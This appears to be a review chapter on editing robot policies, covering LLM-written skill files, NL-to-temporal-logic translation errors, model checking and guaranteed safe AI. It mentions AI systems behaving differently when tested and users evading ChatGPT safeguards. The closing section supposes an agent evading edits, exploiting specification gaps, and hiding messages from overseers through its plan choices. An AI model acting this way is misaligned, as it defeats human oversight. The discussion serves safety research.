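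In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people to predict what two simulated robots would do on small grids. One group had to explain their predictions, and another had to find and correct mistakes in a robot's route. Neither group did significantly better than a control group, immediately or on a second test a day or more later. The groups were small, and the participants learned from demonstrations instead of reading rules. People who reasoned about the costs and rewards behind the robot's choices tended to predict its route better than those who tried to copy earlier examples.

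## Letting a language model write the edit

Someone who can't read a transition table can still tell a robot what it did wrong. In several recent systems, a language model uses such a remark to change the code, saved instructions or logic formula that the robot acts on. ReStruct, for example, used a vision-language model to turn preferences into formulas. The person no longer has to write logic, but must check whether the model's translation means what they said.

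### From a remark to a skill file

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which the symbolic model is a Python program. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for each task, such as placing a cup upright on a table. The program calls ready-made functions for detecting objects, choosing grasps and moving the arm. While the robot runs the program, a vision model checks each subgoal by answering questions about camera images.

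Suppose the cup slips and the person says "grasp the cup from the top". The correction reaches the robot in four steps:

1. The language model turns the remark into a skill, a short text file containing a rule and possibly some sample code.
2. ARCHITECT adds the file to a library that it keeps from one task to the next.
3. Before the next attempt, the language model receives every file in the library, the task instruction and a record of what the last program did.
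4. It writes a new program, and the robot runs it.

The stored change is therefore advice to the language model. After an edit to a transition table, the planner has to use the new entry, but nothing forces ARCHITECT's next program to follow the skill file.

One skill file in the paper came from a correction about putting a pasta box on a shelf. The person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf", not to let go too high and not to finish while still holding the box. In the resulting file, the arm moves to its estimated position above the shelf, descends by up to 25 centimetres until it meets a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper.

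The person hadn't mentioned a distance or a force. The language model also extended the rule to any object and any surface of uncertain height, and suggested a slightly higher force for soft surfaces. These additions make the rule reusable, but someone who only watches the robot put down a pasta box has no reason to check them.

### Whether saved corrections help with the next task

Chen and colleagues tested this with six people, who each took part in all six conditions. The conditions varied the task, whether the person could correct the robot and whether the robot could use saved skills. The first task was to place a cup on a table and the second a pasta box on a shelf. Both require a firm grasp, enough clearance and a gentle release.

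The robot failed the box task for all six participants when it had neither corrections nor saved skills. It succeeded for four of them when it could use the skills that each participant had saved on the cup task, again without corrections. When participants could correct the robot, saved skills reduced the average number of corrections from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial, and three participants needed none.

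These results are promising but come from very few people. If saved skills made no difference, four changes all in the same direction would occur about one time in eight. The saved skills were tested in the final round, so practice may also explain part of the drop in corrections.

The library contains rules only for failures that someone corrected. The robot succeeded on the box task for all three participants who had made two or more corrections on the cup task, and for one of the three who had made a single correction. The module that chooses grasps is unreliable, and a poor grasp sometimes worked by luck. Nobody corrected it when that happened, so the library had no rule for the next time.

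A missed failure has the same effect, because participants gave corrections when the vision model reported a failed subgoal. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 vision-language failure detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. ARCHITECT's checks may be more or less accurate.

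In a separate test on eight tasks, an expert could give up to five corrections per task before the researchers ran the final program ten times. Of the 80 runs, 65 succeeded. When a vision-language model gave the corrections instead, 30 succeeded. The expert could see, for example, that the gripper was releasing objects too high because the robot had misjudged the depth. π₀.₅ succeeded in 29 of 80 runs, but it received no corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from editable code and how much from expert help.

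### Turning many corrections into reusable functions

ARCHITECT loads its whole library before every attempt, which becomes impractical as the library grows. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MEMO, which retrieves only the relevant entries from a library called a skillbook.

When a person interrupts the robot, a language model paraphrases the remark and stores it with the current action and object. It may also extract more general advice, such as turning "you hit the table while you were moving" into a rule about keeping a safe height above the table. If the robot completes a step without interruption, the model turns the code for that step into a reusable function by replacing fixed positions with variables.

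For a new step, MEMO scores each stored entry by how similar its action and object are to the new ones:

r = (λ₁ · cos(q_act, v_act) + λ₂ · cos(q_obj, v_obj)) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

q stands for the new step and v for the stored entry. Both are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, cos measures how similar two lists are, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the action and the object count. The search can therefore find advice about "grabbing" a handle when the robot plans to "grasp" one. The language model refers to the retrieved advice and functions when it writes new code.

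Between sessions, MEMO groups entries that share an action and object. The language model condenses each group, removing repetition and anything that conflicts with the function from a successful attempt. Fifty remarks about opening doors might become a few rules and one door-opening function.

Twenty participants gave 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. The number per task ranged from two for opening a fridge to 37 for seasoning food. Christie and colleagues then tested MEMO on five new simulated tasks without further corrections. Average success was 78%, compared with about 30% at the start of the study, when the skillbook was empty.

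With the same corrections but no clustering, the success rate was only 42%. On the task of pouring from a can, it was 40% without clustering and 100% with it, because the unclustered version retrieved advice unrelated to pouring. Storing more corrections can therefore make a robot perform worse unless they are also sorted.

On a real robot arm, MEMO succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with clustering and 21 without. People could give up to five new corrections during each attempt, so these trials were not zero-shot.

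Clustering also takes the stored rules further from what people said. In their published prompts, Christie and colleagues instruct the model not to store feedback word for word and, in a second prompt, to shorten the stored text while keeping every "do" and "don't". But the method also discards feedback that conflicts with successful code, and it counts code as successful if nobody interrupted it. Suppose a robot carries a full cup over a laptop and nobody objects. MEMO could save that movement as a function, then might remove a later remark about keeping drinks away from the laptop as a contradiction. This is a possible consequence of the design that the study did not observe.

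### Lay users who shape a driving policy

ARCHITECT and MEMO write code that calls existing movement functions. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) instead uses a language model to restructure a policy that controls steering, accelerator and brake directly. A user gives instructions and demonstrations, and the language model writes a program with named quantities such as "desired speed". Training on the demonstrations then sets the numbers in the program. A new instruction therefore leads to retraining, so this is not an edit in the sense of the red-light correction.

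In a study, 34 people, 29 of them with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a car to drive in a racing game. Half used InterPReT. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. On the training track, under normal conditions, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, but the InterPReT group used 44% less demonstration data. The InterPReT group's cars were significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers disturbed the controls. The two groups rated their systems equally usable.

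InterPReT users could also read a plain-English summary of the policy. One participant learned from it, without needing to read the code, that the program used a quantity named "border" to detect sharp corners. The participant then asked for maximum speed when "border" was below 0.4, and the model wrote that threshold into the program.

The summary was less useful for predicting behaviour. InterPReT users did not expect significantly better driving on new tracks than the other group did, although their cars did drive better there. It describes the program's structure and some constants, but the demonstrations determine most of the numbers. If someone says "go fast" while driving slowly, the policy learns that this slow speed is fast. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't follow an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations".

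### Errors in translating ordinary language

Translation errors are easier to measure in formulas than in robot code, because researchers can compare the meaning of a formula with the intended one. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) gives an example in which the instruction is to go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there. The language model wrote

♦(monument ∧ photo) ∧ □monument

when the correct formula was

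♦(monument ∧ photo ∧ □monument)

The two formulas differ only in where one bracket closes. In the first, "always at the monument" applies from the beginning, so a robot that starts anywhere else breaks the rule immediately.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven language models on 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The four strongest models were right on the first attempt 81% to 89% of the time, and the weakest 7%. In a third of the cases, experts had found a faulty translation or missing information, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use.

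*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a much higher error rate: its own system produced a formula with the wrong meaning in 72.2% of tests. An automatic filter checked for contradictions, formulas that are always true and invalid syntax, but caught only 28.4% of the errors. The rest were reasonable formulas that described some other behaviour. About 28% of the errors confused "until" with related operators. One of these, "weak until", matches the everyday meaning of "until". People also confuse that meaning with the logical one, so a user who checks the formula may miss the mistake.

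*LTLGuard* (2026) includes requirements that could plausibly be translated into several formulas with different meanings. Even a better translator couldn't choose between them without more information from the user.

### Paraphrasing the formula back

Ye and Yin propose having a second translator describe the formula in ordinary language. The user either accepts the description or explains what is wrong, in which case the first model tries again. In one example, a window blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The paraphrase showed that the formula only required the blind to be closed at some point in that time. After one correction, the model replaced "eventually" with "always".

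With up to ten rounds, the four strongest models produced an accepted formula in 98% to 99.2% of cases. Language models also simulated the user in this test, but experts checked 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629.

The second translator receives the formula but not the original request, so it can't fill in what the user probably meant. By contrast, in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked each model to explain its formula in the same response as the formula itself, and InterPReT's language model writes its summary before the code. In both cases, the explanation could describe the intended behavior and miss an error in the formula or code.

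Paraphrasing works less well if the user can't say what is wrong. When Ye and Yin replaced specific corrections with a message to try again, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for two strong models and 26 for two weak ones. But specific corrections don't always help. A small model asked to formalise four requirements for a delivery robot had still captured only one after ten rounds, although the user repeatedly listed the others.

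Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of 160 with the four strongest models. The study doesn't report how many of these formulas were correct. To estimate the effect of careless checking, Ye and Yin made the automatic judge accept wrong formulas 10% of the time:

| Translator | Accepted with the careless judge | Correct with the careless judge | Correct with the normal judge |
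|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100.0% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 62.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.0% | 37.0% | 44.0% |

Each additional round gives a careless user another chance to accept a wrong formula. If the formula stays wrong for ten rounds and the user has a 10% chance of mistakenly accepting it in each, the chance that they accept it at some point is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A strong translator reduces this risk by presenting fewer wrong formulas. Participants in the capture-the-flag study readily approved faulty specifications, so the error rate could exceed 10%, although comparing two sentences is probably easier than analysing a formula.

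The lunchbox task shows which mistakes a paraphrase can reveal. Suppose a user asks for the banana first and the language model changes S0 but not S2. An accurate paraphrase would be "pick up the banana, drop it in the box, pick up the banana again and drop it in the box". Most people would notice the mistake. But an accurate paraphrase of the original formula would sound right, and the user would have to notice without help that it doesn't specify what goes into the box each time.

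### Asking questions and showing example runs

A system can also refer uncertain translations to the user. *ConformalNL2LTL* uses 200 examples with known answers to set the level of uncertainty at which it does this. For target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, it referred 0%, 2.5% and 4% of test cases. The test cases resembled the examples, so more unusual requests might lead to more referrals or more errors. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a paraphrase to score each formula and withholds those that score badly. In one case, it withheld a formula because the paraphrase had the wrong time limits.

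Watching the robot can reveal mistakes that no paraphrase of a formula would, such as a poor grasp, but only in the situation the robot is in. Watching it place a pasta box on a hard shelf doesn't show what a force of 5 newtons would do to a cake. A plain-language description of the skill file could at least draw attention to that number. But the accuracy of Ye and Yin's paraphrases depends on the simple structure of formulas, and none of these studies measured how accurately a language model can describe robot code to the person whose correction produced it.

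## What editing offers human oversight and where it stops

An edit, whether written by a person or a language model, is a small change to an explicit model. Someone responsible for the robot can find the entry behind a fault, record who changed it and why, and check the new rules before the robot moves. Retraining makes all of this harder. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour after fine-tuning may come from accidental correlations in the new data rather than from the requirement that prompted the fine-tuning.

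A useful record of the red-light correction would contain the old and new probabilities, the editor's name, the reason for the change and any test results. If the car later began stopping in the wrong places, an overseer could restore the old probabilities and see whether the problem went away.

### Checking the edited rules

Suppose one person edits the lunchbox table so that only the sandwich counts as a first item, and another person edits the same original table so that only the burger counts. The two edits change different entries, so ordinary software could merge them without reporting a conflict, but in the merged table neither item leads out of S0.

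A reachability test finds this mistake. It starts a list with S0 and repeatedly adds every stage that some proposition leads to from a stage already on the list.

| Round | Stages reached in the original table | Stages reached in the merged table |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S0 | S0 |
| 1 | S0, S1, trap | S0, trap |
| 2 | S0, S1, S2, trap | S0, trap |
| 3 | S0, S1, S2, S3, trap | |
| 4 | S0, S1, S2, S3, goal, trap | |

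The second round adds nothing to the merged table's list, so the test stops there. The goal is not on the list, so the robot cannot complete the task whatever it does. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes storing models in a form that would reveal this kind of mistake during the merge and show which constraint the combined edits break.

Some faulty tables pass the reachability test, including the banana-first table in which the editor forgot to change S2. A model checker can test more demanding rules by searching every path through a finite model for one that breaks a given rule. If the rule is that every path to the goal includes a sandwich or a burger, the checker returns the sequence banana, drop, banana, drop for this table, which shows the editor where the table goes wrong.

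To test "never o", the checker records whether o has occurred and looks for a path that reaches the goal after it has. The original table has no such path, because o always leads to the trap and the trap has no exit. Suppose an editor wants the arm to continue after lightly touching an obstacle while carrying the sandwich, and redirects o in S1 back to S1. The goal is still reachable, but the checker finds the violating sequence sandwich, obstacle, drop, banana, drop.

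This search shows only that a robot that completes the task has not touched an obstacle on the way. To show that the robot never touches one, even if it doesn't finish the task, the checker has to search the combined model of 756 pairs of square and stage. It follows the planner's actions from every possible starting square and confirms that none leads to an obstacle. If the arm can slip sideways, the search has to include every square where it might end up.

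The merged table can pass this test too, because a robot that stands still never touches an obstacle. Such a robot also obeys the rule that any banana it picks up must later go into the box, because it never picks one up. Kim and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction, in which a rule holds only because the situation it covers never arises. An overseer therefore has to check both that the robot avoids harm and that it can finish the task.

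A checker can also compare the tables from before and after an edit by looking for a sequence that completes the task under only one of them. For the sandwich-only edit, one of the shortest is burger, drop, banana, drop, which the editor meant to rule out. A difference that did not involve starting with the burger would be a side effect.

These tests are less straightforward on a learned table, which may have small fractions where the ideal table has zeros. If the test counts every entry above zero as a route, almost any stage may appear reachable. The overseer then needs to choose a threshold or calculate the probability of reaching the goal.

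### What a proof leaves out

The lunchbox map covers only the position of the robot's hand, so the proof that the hand avoids obstacles is still correct if the elbow knocks over a mug. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point about the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the physical landing would succeed. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

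Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula for including the model's errors in a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The robot then obeys the rule with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a lunch that takes 40 steps, this is 96% if ε is 0.1%, but only 67% if ε is 1%. The proof is valid in both cases, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well someone has measured ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which sets out a research direction rather than a finished system, proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic summary of it together. It cites early work in which the error of such a summary can be measured.

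Trials on the robot are another way to estimate the risk. If a robot fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p

When n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In the lunchbox and cabinet trials on the Jaco arm, the planner apparently chose suitable steps in all 120 runs, which gives a bound of 2.5%. But those runs covered six different tables, with 20 runs each, so the bound for any one table is about 15%.

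Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without intervention would show that a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the result could stop applying if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

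Each edit makes the earlier trials less relevant, because they tested different rules. A checker can be rerun on the new table, but repeating physical trials takes robot time. In their survey of code for robots, Li and colleagues say that the resources needed to get trustworthy test results are an increasingly important obstacle, since programs now take little effort to write.

### Hazards without a symbol

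The lunchbox vocabulary has no proposition for a person's hand. If the map marks the hand's square as empty, a path through it will pass the checker, and no one can write a rule against touching hands until someone adds a symbol for them. Kim and colleagues give a similar example of a cabinet door that looks accessible in the robot's description of the scene but is jammed inside.

Reading the table won't reveal hazards that it leaves out. An overseer would do better to start with a list of hazards, then ask which proposition would detect each one and which rule would respond to it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly recommends listing the threats directly and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

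The best reply is that a model can leave out a lot and still be safe if it errs on the side of caution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this sound overapproximation. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. In the lunchbox example, the model would treat every square as an obstacle unless the sensors confirm that it is clear. The robot would then avoid a hand even without a symbol for hands. But it would also avoid a harmless napkin, and if too many squares were uncertain, it could no longer reach the goal.

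The same reply recommends a run-time monitor, which compares what the robot observes with what the model predicts and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. A monitor could detect the jammed door, but only after the robot has pulled it and it hasn't moved. A monitor can't detect a hazard that has no effect on the robot's sensors, such as fumes when the robot has only a camera.

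### Models that cause behaviour and models that only describe it

Suppose researchers record a neural network packing 1,000 lunches and fit an automaton to the recordings. The automaton might predict every step correctly even though the network never uses it. Redirecting the automaton's burger entry would change its prediction but not the robot's behaviour, much as happened with edits to the comparison network in the 2019 lunchbox experiments.

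Accurate predictions therefore don't show that an edit will work. The overseer has to change an entry by enough to reverse the plan and see whether the robot responds as the model predicts. Testing several entries also helps, because a model may control only some decisions, as ENAP's automaton does.

Khandelwal and colleagues draw a related distinction between giving a network rules as input and enforcing them on its output. A network may learn to follow rules in its input, but nothing guarantees that it will follow a new rule.

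A model that only describes behaviour can still help people predict what the robot is likely to do next, and a departure from the usual pattern can prompt someone to investigate. But the model is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings.

Developers can make an extracted model editable by letting it choose the robot's actions, as Pan and colleagues did with the vision-language-action model FLOWER. This gives the overseer a replacement they can edit, but it does not explain the original network. The replacement therefore needs its own tests, even if the original has a good record.

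### When the controller departs from the rules

A model that helps choose the robot's actions may not fully control them. In ReStruct's block-pushing trials, the robot sometimes completed the task while ignoring the requested order. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools, so it may not yet be possible to prove that the neural controller always follows the rules. A proof can also fail to apply if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

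Another approach leaves the network unverified and ensures that a simpler controller can always take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. The network may act as long as the robot stays in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe.

For example, suppose an arm moves towards a wall at 5 cm per step and its brake needs 20 cm to stop it. At 30 cm from the wall, two more steps would leave 20 cm, so the network may continue. At 25 cm, two more steps would leave only 15 cm, so the system switches to the brake at the next step, with 20 cm left. The overseer needs a reliable two-step prediction and a reliable brake, but doesn't need to understand the network. A shield relies on similar reasoning. Both can fail if the model of motion is wrong, for example if the arm is carrying a heavy pan that makes it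 slower to stop.

Ammann describes another possibility, the neural certificate, which is a mathematical object, often a neural network, whose existence proves that a controller has some desired property. The traditional example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that falls as the system moves towards a stable condition. Finding such a function can be very difficult, but checking one is much easier, so AI systems could search for one and a small, trusted program could check it.

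### Side effects and emergencies

In the edited cabinet table, picking up a dropped key can fail the task. A model checker can find this path if someone asks whether picking up the key twice ever leads to the trap, but an editor who hasn't thought about dropped keys is unlikely to ask. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification.

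The tests used to judge a robot can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a faulty test. The test either required something the instruction hadn't mentioned or had a success condition that contradicted the instruction. An overseer who edited the policy after such a failure might damage rules that were already correct.

Editing is also too slow for emergencies. People took several minutes to edit even small prediction trees, but an arm moving towards someone's face has to stop immediately. The stop should work without the transition table, because the table itself may be wrong. The stop also has to suit the situation, since an arm that lets go when it stops could drop a hot pan.

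Editing and stopping can still work together. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an option from Dalrymple and colleagues' paper in which a system is approved for a limited time, then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. A lunch-packing robot could return to rest after every lunch and load any new rules there, so that the rules don't change while it is in a position from which it can't obey them. Kim and colleagues think current methods of deciding when to intervene during a task are immature.

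### What structure costs

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that is right, developers who need the best performance will keep using networks without editable rules. The evidence so far is mixed. ENAP outperformed much larger vision-language-action models on several tasks, but the unedited Overcooked trees performed well below the neural network.

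Li and colleagues found that robot programs tend to outperform end-to-end policies when the structure of a task changes, and in several long or constrained tasks. On benchmarks that alter familiar tasks, the reported success rates of agents that write and repair code are well above the published rates for end-to-end policies. Some of this advantage comes from repeated testing. In one such system, ASPIRE, detailed feedback from each run and a library of saved skills together raised average success from 14% to 62%. Searching over many program versions added another 10 percentage points.

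Developers can also put the structure around a network instead of inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework accepts an uninterpretable AI system as long as a verifier can show that its outputs are safe. This would allow today's end-to-end policies, but it gives the overseer less to edit. The overseer can forbid an action with a rule around the network, but has no table for correcting the task or changing its order.

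### The case for guaranteed safety

The checks on the lunchbox table are a small example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the model. In the lunchbox task, the world model is the grid and its rules of motion, the specification is the formula □¬o, and the verifier is the model checker.

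Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems. Testers may miss a serious failure, and an attacker may be better at finding one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

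They grade each part of the framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A proof for the lunchbox grid would probably reach level 9 on their 0-to-10 verifier scale. "Never o" would reach only about level 3 on the 0-to-7 specification scale, because it is a handwritten rule about one limited danger, whereas a level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every situation. A better verifier would therefore add little safety to the lunchbox robot, while a more complete specification could add a lot.

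Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. That is correct, but moving the problem can help if the model is easier to examine than the AI system, and the lunchbox map is much easier to examine than a network with billions of weights. Ammann accepts that, as verification improves, trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions that people have to check. People's poor results at judging specifications are therefore evidence against relying on these checks without much better tools.

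Dickson questions whether anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. One proposal would have verifiers prove that a DNA sequence is harmless before a machine makes it. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a virus in an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking only whether any protein from the virus could help it enter a human cell, and passing the sequence if none could. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, much as the lunchbox robot refuses to pass a napkin. This narrower check requires less calculation, but it doesn't rule out other ways a sequence might cause harm.

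Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to doubts about world models, arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that accurate prediction is possible, but it doesn't show that people could read the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability.

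Their solution is to allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting one action. On the lunchbox grid, a model might assume that a person can move to any neighbouring square at each step, so the planner would have to keep the arm clear of all of them. In a small kitchen, this could leave the arm with nowhere to move. Household robots are one of the paper's examples, yet *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, and more promising in areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

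There has been less physical testing than supporters originally planned. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to demonstrate such guarantees in physical systems as well as software. ARIA has since cancelled the second phase of its call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, although the first-phase projects will continue. ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the physical methods failed, but one of the main efforts to test them will produce fewer results.

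### From robot arms to more capable agents

Experiments on robots support some claims about editing, while other claims rest on tests in simulation or argument. The table lists the most direct evidence from the work described so far.

| Claim | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Editing learned rules can give a robot a new task | Physical arm: 75 of 80 runs succeeded with edited tables |
| Editing learned rules can remove a mistake | Simulated car, with a fault added by the researchers |
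| A check can stop an unsafe plan before the robot starts | Physical robot: Spot declined two tasks for which it had no safe skill |
| People can edit a learned policy that they did not build | Overcooked players and users of prediction systems |
| Editing can control an agent that plans better than its overseers | Argument only |

The lunchbox planner is easy to control by editing because its goal is in the table and an edit leaves nothing of the old goal. If a more capable agent's goals were in its network weights, changing a separate set of rules might restrict what it did without changing what it was trying to achieve. None of the editing experiments included an agent that might try to get around an edit.

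Such an agent could also exploit gaps in the rules more. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a strong planner is optimising against it. An agent with a reason to keep the sandwich out of the box could pack the same banana twice and still pass every check against the lunchbox formula.

Even a correct specification usually allows several plans, and an agent could choose between them for reasons that its overseers don't know. For example, it could use the choice to send a hidden message, since choosing one of eight equally short routes to the sandwich can convey three bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only acceptable one, so that the agent can only provide it or decline to answer. On a grid, an overseer could do this by numbering the shortest routes and accepting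 only the first. An arm with continuously moving joints has far more acceptable movements, and specifying just one would take much more detail than the editable rules in these experiments contain.
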